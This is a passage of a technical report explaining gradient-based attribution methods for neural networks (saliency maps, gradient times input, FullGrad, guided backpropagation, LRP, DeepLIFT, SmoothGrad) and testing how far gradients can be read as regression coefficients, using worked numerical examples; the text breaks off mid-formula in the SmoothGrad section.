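# Gradient-based attribution methods and the assumption that gradients act like regression coefficients

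## Why would a gradient be read as a regression coefficient?

Gradient-based attribution methods are techniques for explaining a neural network's output. They produce an attribution, which is a list of numbers recording how much each input feature or internal unit mattered to one output. They calculate these numbers by differentiation, measuring how fast the output changes as a feature changes. Researchers have applied them to image classifiers, where the features are pixels, to models that predict the properties of molecules, and to language models. The idea comes from linear regression, where the derivative of the prediction with respect to a feature is that feature's coefficient, and analysts have long inspected coefficients to find out what a model relies on. A network has no such coefficients, so researchers use its derivatives instead, in the hope that these also show what the model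 relies on.

### Scores, softmax and derivatives

A network that classifies images is a function. It takes a long list of numbers, x1 to xN, one for each feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 of them, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network returns one number per class, the class score (or logit). A final step, softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities:

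P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the score of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so one class's probability can rise only if another's falls.

Each unit in the layers between input and output takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Without these nonlinear functions, all the layers together would be equivalent to one linear formula, which could be explained without a special method.

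The partial derivative of a score with respect to feature xi is the rate at which the score changes when xi changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. The input gradient is the vector of all these derivatives at a particular input. One way to estimate it is to change each feature slightly in turn and rerun the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a single colour value rises from 232 to 233 and the score for "cat" falls from 96.5% to 96.4%, a rate of about −0.1 percentage points per unit. Repeating this for every feature of the photograph above would take 150,529 runs of the network, one per feature and one for the unaltered image.

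Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, takes far less computation. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) writes the derivative as a sum over all paths from a feature to the score. Each path contributes the product of the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. Backpropagation works backwards from the score layer by layer, so paths that overlap share the arithmetic for the part they have in common. One forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative for every feature at once, and this efficiency is a good part of the appeal.

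It makes a difference whether one differentiates the score or the probability. Applying the chain rule to softmax gives

∂P_c/∂xi = P_c × (∂S_c/∂xi − Σ_k P_k ∂S_k/∂xi)

so the gradient of a probability mixes in the gradients of all the other classes. It also shrinks towards zero as P_c approaches 1, which means that it is smallest where the classifier is most certain. The early papers did not all make the same choice.

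### What a coefficient means

A linear regression predicts with the formula f(x) = β0 + β1x1 + ... + βNxN. The usual reading of a coefficient, as Molnar puts it in *Interpretation*, is that raising a numerical feature by one unit changes the estimated outcome by the feature's weight. Suppose a model prices houses at 2,000 dollars per square metre plus 15,000 dollars for a garden. Ten more square metres add 20,000 dollars, provided the garden stays as it is. The definition of a partial derivative contains the same proviso about the other features, and for a linear function the two quantities coincide:

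(f(x + h·ej) − f(x)) / h = βj = ∂f/∂xj

where h·ej is a step of size h in feature j alone. Neither h nor x appears in the answer. A step of one square metre and a step of a hundred give the same rate, and every house gets the same coefficient. A network's gradient generally has neither property: the rate depends on the size of the step and on where one stands.

People read coefficients to learn about the world (do gardens raise prices?) or about the fitted formula (what does this model do with gardens?). A gradient can only help directly with the formula. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) note in the appendix to *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that local gradients explain the model, which may or may not have captured the true situation.

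### Where the assumption comes from

In this report, the coefficient assumption is the assumption that a network's gradient can be read like regression coefficients. It developed over several papers.

Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain individual predictions. Existing feature-selection methods ranked features once for a whole data set, which can hide that different features determine different predictions. For a two-class classifier, they defined the explanation vector at an input x0 as the gradient of the model's probability for the positive class at x0. The sign of an entry shows whether raising that feature a little would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows how strongly. Regression coefficients are ordinarily read the same way, but here the reading applies only at x0.

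Their chemistry experiment is the best early argument for reading a gradient as a regression coefficient. They trained a Gaussian process classifier (a smooth probabilistic model, not a neural network) on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations in the Ames test, a standard laboratory assay. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They then ranked the substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 further compounds. Nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to counteract mutations had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

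An ordinary regression might have produced a similar ranking, but it would have had more trouble with steroids. An epoxide, a particular group of atoms, tends to make molecules mutagenic, and almost all the non-steroids that contained one had a positive gradient for it. Almost all the steroids that contained one had a gradient just below zero, which agrees with an earlier laboratory finding that steroids are immune to this effect. The gradient can differ from molecule to molecule, but a linear model without interaction terms has to give epoxides one coefficient for all molecules. The conditions were favourable, though, because the model was smooth and each feature was a count with a chemical meaning, so it made sense to ask what happens when a count goes up by one. It is much less clear what adding one unit of green to a single pixel would mean.

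Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, carried the idea over to deep image classifiers, and they began from the linear case explicitly. Suppose the score of class c for an image I, written as one long vector of pixel values, were

S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c

Then, they argue, it is easy to see that the magnitude of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, so they replaced it near the given image I0 by its first-order Taylor expansion, that is, by its tangent at that image:

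S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I0

The gradient w now takes the place of the regression weights. Plotting its absolute value at each pixel gives a saliency map. Unlike Baehrens and colleagues, they differentiated the class score rather than the probability. They give a reason for preferring the score elsewhere in the paper, where they generate images that maximise a class. An optimiser can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others.

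The clearest statements of the coefficient assumption come from two papers that criticize its simplest form. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) says that practitioners regularly inspect the coefficients of linear models to measure feature importance, and that the natural counterpart for deep models is the gradient of the prediction score with respect to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) again calls gradients "a natural analog of the model coefficients" and concludes that the product of gradient and feature value is a reasonable starting point. Both papers then argue that the plain gradient is inadequate and propose integrated gradients, which keeps the analogy but averages gradients between a baseline and the input.

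### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues looked at the size of the weight, while Sundararajan and colleagues looked at the weight times the value of the feature. These quantities measure different things and can rank features in opposite orders, even in a linear model.

Ancona and colleagues show this with two investments. A linear model predicts total capital in ten years as

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

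Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients, and the second investment's is nearly ten times the first's. Suppose this person put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 came from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but the total requires 10,000.) The first investment therefore supplied more than ten times as much of the final capital as the second, despite its smaller coefficient.

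The coefficient is the sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The amount supplied is the contribution, which is how much of the output the feature accounts for relative to a reference value, such as zero dollars in the investment example. More generally, the reference is an input x′, called a baseline. In a linear model, the contribution of feature j is βj(xj − x′j), and these contributions add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). For images, a common baseline is a black picture, on the reasoning that assigning blame or credit to a cause implies a comparison with its absence. Sensitivity needs no baseline, but it doesn't measure what the feature's presence added to the output.

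In a linear score, a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing, so the size of the weight cannot measure the pixel's importance in every sense. Simonyan and colleagues found the link between weight and importance easy to see, but they also explain more carefully that a large derivative marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. This second explanation is a correct description of sensitivity.

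Ancona and colleagues write that the two kinds of attribution converge only when the model is linear. Taken literally, this contradicts their own example, in which the model is linear and the rankings are reversed. However, in a linear model, multiplying a feature's sensitivity by the change in that feature does give its contribution. This conversion fails when the model is nonlinear.

Reading a gradient as a regression coefficient can fail badly. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post about integrated gradients on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, uses a photograph of a fireboat that Google's Inception network classified correctly with a probability of 0.999961. If the network were linear with no intercept, gradient times pixel value, summed over the image, would equal that probability. The actual sum was 0.000046. The output had flattened near the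 input, a condition called saturation, and a gradient taken on the flat part doesn't reflect whatever raised the output earlier. Some flattening is bound to occur in the softmax probability used here, but Sundararajan and colleagues found in their 2016 experiments that the class scores before softmax flatten as well.

Baehrens and colleagues had already described a related problem. In a data set with one class in a middle cluster and the other class on both sides of it, the probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though the horizontal coordinate alone determines the class.

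### A running example

A function with two features is enough to show the difficulty, and small enough to check by hand:

F(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2

The part with x1 is a one-variable network that Sundararajan and colleagues used as a counterexample in 2017; the second feature is there for comparison. The input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the input, 1 − x1 is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and F = 1 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. At the baseline, the ReLU gives 1 and F = 0. If attributions measure contribution, those for the two features should therefore sum to 1.5.

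No term of F contains both features, so there is little room to dispute how much each one contributes to the output. Whatever the other feature's value, moving x1 from 0 to 2 adds 1 and moving x2 from 0 to 1 adds 0.5.

F consists of two linear models joined at x1 = 1. Below that point F = x1 + 0.5·x2, and above it F = 1 + 0.5·x2. An analyst who knew only the second formula would see a regression in which x1 has a coefficient of zero and the intercept is 1. The contribution of x1 is now in the intercept, so anyone inspecting only the coefficients would miss it. In the fireboat example, almost the whole score was similarly in the constant term of the tangent.

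### Four claims inside one assumption

Reading a gradient as a set of coefficients commits one to several claims, and some can hold while others fail.

- The linear fit is good near the input. For a smooth function this is true in the limit of tiny steps, by the definition of a derivative; what is open is how fast the error grows as the steps get larger. In the running example the fit at (2, 1) is perfect, as long as x1 stays above 1.

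- The fit holds over a useful range. People who ask what a feature did usually have its removal in mind, and removal is a large step. Setting x1 to 0 in the example lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, while the tangent at the input predicts no change.

- The coefficients are unique. At a single point they are: as Sundararajan and colleagues observe, two networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, however differently someone built them. But a linear description of a whole neighbourhood depends on which inputs belong to it. A line fitted to F in x1, with points on both sides of the bend, has a slope somewhere between 0 and 1 that varies with the choice of points. Mucsányi and colleagues name this as a reason why explanation methods disagree, since nothing guarantees that they use the same neighbourhood. Regression has its own version of the problem when features are correlated.

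- The coefficients show importance. This is a separate claim, because it can fail even when the linear description is exact, as it did for the two investments. Mucsányi and colleagues warn against confusing two statements: that the gradient gives the true rates of change for tiny, independent changes in each pixel, which is a mathematical fact, and that it lists the true causes of a prediction, which does not follow. At the input (2, 1) the derivative of F with respect to x1 is exactly 0, and as a sensitivity that is the right answer. Read as importance, it would give x2 all the credit for an output of which x1 supplied two thirds.

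## What do the plain gradient and its altered forms measure?

A saliency map is the simplest way to treat a network's gradient as a set of coefficients, because it does little more than plot the gradient. Some later researchers multiplied the gradient by the pixel values, and others changed the rules backpropagation uses to calculate it. Both changes affect what the resulting numbers measure.

### From the gradient to a saliency map

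To make a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues backpropagate the score of one class to the pixels, which gives a derivative for every colour value in the image. They then drop the signs, and at each pixel they keep only the largest of the three remaining numbers:

M_ij = max over c of |∂S/∂x_ijc|

Here i and j are the pixel's row and column, and c runs over red, green and blue. A pixel with derivatives of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 gets the value 0.4. This reduces the 150,528 derivatives of a 224 by 224 photograph to 50,176 values, one per pixel. The maps in their paper average the results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

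Without the signs, the map no longer shows whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give a reason why dropping the signs can help with photographs. A dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, so the sign depends on the lighting as much as on the ball. In a data set of handwritten digits, where the strokes are always white, a positive sign does mean evidence for the class. How to combine the colour channels is also a matter of convention. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues added the absolute values of the three colour channels instead of taking the largest.

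Simonyan and colleagues tested whether their maps show where an object is by entering the localisation contest of ILSVRC-2013, a yearly competition on photographs from the ImageNet collection. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm used these colours to divide the image into foreground and background, and they drew a box around the largest connected piece of foreground. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained on image labels without any boxes, yet it beat the fully supervised system the same group had entered the year before, which had an error of 50.0%.

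The result is weak evidence for the coefficient assumption. The map only had to put enough of its brightest pixels on the object, because the segmentation step spread the selection to the rest of it. Large derivatives evidently tend to fall on the object, but the contest did not test whether the size of a derivative measures the importance of its pixel.

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested more directly whether pixels with large gradients are important. Google's Inception network recognised a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938, yet most pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. These figures come from a single image, but the researchers report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too. The gradients may still have measured sensitivity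 correctly, because a derivative describes the effect of tiny changes and blacking out a region is a large change.

### Multiplying by the input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, report that saliency maps improve substantially if one multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel. The product, gradient times input, estimates a contribution instead of a sensitivity. If the tangent at x were accurate all the way down to an input of zeros, then

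f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i xi · ∂f/∂xi

and each term on the right would be one feature's share of the difference. In a linear model this is exact, and it matches the contribution relative to a baseline of zero.

Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a pixel with the value zero an attribution of zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, however large the derivatives there are. The encoding determines which pixels disappear. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so roughly average colours would disappear instead of black ones.

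Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes a map harder to judge by eye. Maps of gradient times input look sharper than plain gradients, but a sharp edge in the photograph produces a sharp edge in the product even if the gradient has none. Some of the added sharpness may therefore come from the photograph.

### A patchwork of linear models

How good the estimate is depends on how good the tangent is. In a ReLU network, the tangent is exact near the input. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, all the other operations are weighted sums and added constants. For a network with two hidden layers,

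f(x) = w3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the W's are weights, the b's are the added constants (biases), and D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying out gives

f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

w(x) = w3·D2·W2·D1·W1

b(x) = w3·D2·W2·D1·b1 + w3·D2·b2 + b3

For almost every input x, a small enough change leaves every unit on or off as before, so w and b stay the same. The exceptions are inputs at which some unit is exactly at its switching point. These inputs form thin boundaries between regions, and within each region the network is exactly affine, meaning linear with an intercept, with the gradient w as its coefficient vector. This also holds for networks with max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. It does not hold for softmax or for smooth nonlinear functions such as the sigmoid, so the result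 applies to the class scores of ReLU networks but not to their probabilities.

Researchers still use these local models in practice. *DASH* (2026) presents a method for finding counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that bring the output below a target value. The search produces many candidate points. These may lie in different regions, where one set of coefficients would not be enough, so the method uses the local models at several of the points to propose new changes to the original input.

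Each region also has its own intercept. In the running example, F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) + 0.5·x2, the intercept is 0 when x1 is below 1 and 1 when x1 is above 1. Analysts usually ignore the intercept of a regression, which is harmless when they compare cases because every case has the same one. In a network, the intercept depends on which units are on, and therefore on the input.

### Attributing the intercept

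Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, worked out what the intercept consists of. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k, and it follows that gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. With biases there is a second sum:

f(x) = Σ_i xi · ∂f/∂xi + Σ_k bk · ∂f/∂bk

The second sum divides the intercept b(x) among the biases. It is calculated like the first, by differentiating the output with respect to each bias and multiplying by that bias. The running example has two biases, the 1 at the front and the 1 inside the ReLU. At (2, 1) the ReLU is off, so the inner bias gets 0 and the outer one gets 1. Adding the 0 for x1 and the 0.5 for x2 gives 1.5, the full output.

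Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that a saliency map alone cannot, in general, satisfy two properties at once: being the same for all inputs in a region, as coefficients are, and determining the output when combined with the input. They explain that a linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, while a map contains only D numbers.

Their own map, FullGrad, is therefore a compromise. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of an image, so the bias terms of each filter form a grid that can be laid over the image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of these grids, rescales them to between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them to a similarly processed map of gradient times input. After this processing, the values no longer add up to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the map also departs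 from the theory by omitting the biases of the fully connected layers.

FullGrad did well in two tests. Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, and FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. They also removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained a classifier on what was left, and FullGrad's choices reduced accuracy most. In a third task, turning an 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the standard version did poorly because it discards the signs of the attributions. A version that kept the signs did much better on this task but worse on the first two tests. They advise users to choose the processing according to the evaluation most relevant to their application. That is sensible for users, but choosing the processing to suit the evaluation makes the scores weaker evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches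 what the network computes.

The running example also shows the limits of the exact decomposition. It credits an output of 1 to a constant, although moving x1 from 0 to 2 produced that output. The division among biases also depends on how one writes the function. The expression x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) for every x1, but the first form has no outer bias, so the credit of 1 at x1 = 2 goes to the −1 inside the ReLU.

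### Saturation

When a network saturates, the intercept accounts for most of the output. At (2, 1) in the running example, the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0.5), so the attributions leave out two thirds of the output. For the fireboat photograph, they left out almost all of the prediction.

The post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog traces the fireboat's score by multiplying all the pixel values by a factor α, which rises from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original photograph). The probability of "fireboat" jumped while the image was still very dark and levelled off once α passed about 0.2. A gradient taken at α = 1 measures the slope on this plateau, where the pixels with the largest derivatives lay below a bridge and had no apparent connection with the fireboat.

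Sundararajan and colleagues had already run this kind of scaling experiment in 2016, on thirty random ImageNet images. The output flattened for every image, in most cases by α = 0.2, even when the final probability was well below 1. Softmax was only part of the cause, because the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. A language model behaved similarly. After "the shareholders claimed more", it gave "than" a probability of 0.53, but the gradient values for those four words were all smaller than 0.006, and the value for "more" was slightly negative.

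The authors suspect that training itself causes the flattening, and that important features have large gradients at first, which shrink after the network has learned the features well. If this is right, a trained network's gradient could be least informative about the features the network has learned best.

Removing one feature at a time does not always solve the problem. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network that amounts to

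y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i1 − i2)

with both inputs equal to 1. The gradient is zero for both. Setting either input to zero also leaves the output at 1, since the other is sufficient. Only removing both reveals that they matter.

Gradient times input can also overstate an input's contribution. For a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), the output and the attribution are both 0 at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the attribution is 10.1, and the bias accounts for the other −10. The slope is correct on both sides of the threshold, but it does not describe how the output changes between zero and the input.

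### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Some methods change how the signal passes back through each ReLU. The earliest was the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which was not originally conceived as a gradient method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see what pattern in an image had activated a given unit. It runs the layers in reverse, putting pooled values back where the maxima were, applying a ReLU to the signal, and filtering it with flipped copies of the original filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that these steps are the same as in backpropagation, except at the ReLU.

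In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures of the higher layers of a network they had built without max-pooling. They therefore combined the deconvnet's rule for passing a signal back through a ReLU with the true derivative's rule, and called the result guided backpropagation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) gives all three rules as formulas. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and R the signal that comes back to it from the layer above. The true derivative passes R on if z is positive. The deconvnet passes R on if R is positive, whatever the value of z. Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

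| z | R | True derivative | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that neither altered rule computes a true gradient, and call the result an "imputed version" of one. They wanted to picture what excites a unit, so it was reasonable to discard the signals of units that inhibit it. But discarding those signals is a poor way to obtain coefficients, because a coefficient is the sum of all the positive and negative paths from a feature to the output.

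In the running example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1), the ReLU has a weight of −1, so the signal that reaches it is always negative, and both altered rules discard it. They give x1 a value of 0 everywhere, even at x1 = 0.5, where the true derivative is 1. Their results also depend on how the function is written. If the same function is written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − 1), both rules give x1 a value of 1 everywhere, even at x1 = 2, where the true derivative is 0.

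Guided backpropagation nevertheless produces attractive pictures. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and found its maps the sharpest of those they compared, though it often failed on images with a uniform background. It was also the worst at showing which pixels belonged to which class in photographs with two objects. This suggests that much of the sharp detail has little to do with the class being explained, and later tests with randomised weights support this.

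### Average slopes: LRP and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also work backwards from the output, but what they pass back is a quantity to be shared out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP in order to break a classifier's decision down into contributions from single pixels. It starts by giving the chosen output a relevance equal to its score. Each unit j then divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

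R_i = Σ_j [w_ji·x_i / (Σ_m w_jm·x_m + b_j)] · R_j

If a unit has no bias and received weighted inputs of 3 and 1, it passes three quarters of its relevance to the first input and one quarter to the second. Implementations add a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so this version is called ε-LRP.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, distributes the difference between a network's output on the real input and its output on a reference input among the input features. The user runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit changed. For a nonlinear unit, the basic rule (called Rescale) divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues compare this ratio, the multiplier, to a partial derivative over a finite step. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the ordinary weights along each path, as backpropagation does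 with slopes and weights.

In the running example, with (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 0.5, instead of the slope at the input, which is 0. The weights of −1 before and after the ReLU cancel, so x1 has a multiplier of 0.5. Since x1 changed by 2, its attribution is 1. x2 gets 0.5, so the attributions add up to 1.5. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives x an attribution of 0.1. In the two-input example above, where either input is enough for the full output, each gets 0.5.

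In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT on generated DNA sequences of 200 letters. They trained a network to recognise sequences that contained both "GATA" and "CAGATG". In the correctly classified sequence they show, DeepLIFT marks both patterns, but gradient times input misses "GATA". This is only one example, but it is clearer than a photograph because we know which patterns should be marked.

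Ancona and colleagues brought these methods into a single table. They proved that ε-LRP and DeepLIFT amount to backpropagation with a different factor in place of the slope f′(z) of each nonlinear unit. Part of the table, with z0 for the value that enters a unit when the network processes the baseline x′, is:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinear unit | Multiplied at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | x_i |
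| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x_i |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z0)) / (z − z0) | x_i − x′_i |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. In a network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, ε-LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues had shown in 2016. They followed the relevance through two layers and found that the activation in each denominator cancels the same activation in the next numerator, leaving only the input, the weights and the on-off pattern of the ReLUs.

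So ε-LRP also saturates, giving (0, 0.5) in the running example. It also loses the relevance that the biases absorb. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) characterises LRP by a conservation rule, under which the relevances in every layer add up to the output. With the formula above, the input relevances add up to the output only if the biases are zero or their shares happen to cancel.

DeepLIFT is the same as ε-LRP when the baseline is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because z0 is then 0 in every unit. If the network also uses ReLUs, all three rows of the table are the same.

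With nonlinear functions other than ReLU, ε-LRP and gradient × input can differ, because ε-LRP uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the slope. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is only about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids. The equivalence under ReLU does not apply to LRP's other propagation rules, including those since developed for transformers.

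If the whole network is linear and the baseline is zero, every method in the table gives the coefficient times the change in the feature. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods agreed on a nearly linear case, a shallow network that judged whether film reviews were positive. In such a network, each word contributes almost independently of the others, and the coefficient assumption is close to true.

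DeepLIFT also has weaknesses. With a reference of zeros, its Rescale rule gives all the credit for min(i1, i2) to the smaller input, and Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule in 2017 to deal with such cases. Products can also cause errors. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2), the output rises from 0 at a baseline of zeros to 1 at (2, 1). If one applies their formula and differentiates the product in the usual way, the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products that avoids this. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) criticizes methods of this kind for needing custom code for each type of component. The versions by Ancona and colleagues need less of it, since a user only has to replace the derivative of each nonlinear function and can leave the rest to standard software.

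### One function, two attributions

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection. They argued that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a requirement they call implementation invariance. The plain gradient meets it because the chain rule guarantees that backpropagation computes the same derivative whatever intermediate steps the network uses.

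Their counterexample for DeepLIFT consists of two small networks:

A = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

If x1 is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. If x1 is below 1, neither is positive, so both networks output 0. A and B are therefore the same function. At the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the methods give these values for x1 and x2:

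| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

The discrepancy comes from the outer ReLU. At the input, the number entering it is 1 in both networks. At the baseline, it is −1 in A and 0 in B. The ReLU outputs 0 for both baseline values, so this difference doesn't affect the network's output, but DeepLIFT uses it to compute the ReLU's average slope, which is (1 − 0)/(1 − (−1)) = 0.5 in A and (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 in B. The inner ReLU(x1) in A has a slope of 1, and the inner ReLU(x1 − 1) in B has an average slope of 2/3. Multiplying the slopes along each path gives x1 a multiplier of 0.5 in A and 2/3 in B.

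Average slopes can break the chain rule in this sense only when a function has two or more features. With a single feature, the intermediate differences cancel, and the product of the average slopes is the average slope of the whole function. The general formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give is for single numbers, so its two sides are in fact equal. With two or more features, many sets of multipliers account for the same total change, and which set DeepLIFT finds depends on the intermediate steps. Both rows of DeepLIFT values add up to 1, the correct total.

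Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP fails in the same way, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim. Whether LRP fails depends on the version. If the denominator leaves out the bias, so that the inputs share all the relevance, LRP gives the same values as DeepLIFT on each network. If the bias is included, ε-LRP equals gradient times input in a ReLU network, so it gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

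How much the failure matters depends on what one wants to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can end at either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on the random starting point, and that this should not change the attributions. Someone studying how one particular network works might accept different attributions for A and B, since they reach their answer by different steps. But the coefficients of a linear model depend only on the function, not on how it is calculated. DeepLIFT's multipliers avoid the zero gradient on the flat part of the curve but lose this property.

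## What does SmoothGrad estimate by averaging over noisy copies?

Like DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad uses information from beyond the input, but it still relies on ordinary gradients. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to remove the speckle from saliency maps. In 2021, other researchers proved that these averages are the coefficients of a regression fitted to the network's outputs.

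### Gradients that differ between identical-looking images

The coefficients of a ReLU network can differ a lot from one linear region to the next. To see how quickly they change, Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line from an image to a copy with very faint noise added, and recorded the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. But the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives changed significantly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

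A made-up function with one feature shows how this can happen:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The graph of f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) looks like a straight line with a slope of 1, because the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01. But the derivative is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Each value is correct for a tiny step, and hardly any of them would help predict how the output changes when x rises by 0.1.

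Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, show that depth makes gradients erratic. They built networks with a single input and 200 ReLUs in each layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values of the input. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

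They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. A path through the network contributes to the gradient only if every ReLU on it is on. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input, but only a quarter are on for both. Each layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two gradients have in common, and after ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. In residual networks, where some connections skip layers, the correlation falls only as 1/√L with suitable rescaling. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the scaling factor.

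The proof covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The single-pixel plot comes from a trained network but follows only one pixel of one image. Together, the proof and the plot make it plausible that much of the speckle in saliency maps comes from rapid changes in the gradient. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, presents SmoothGrad as a remedy for shattered gradients.

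### The method and its original evidence

For an image x and a class score S_c, SmoothGrad computes

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∂S_c/∂x at x + ε_i

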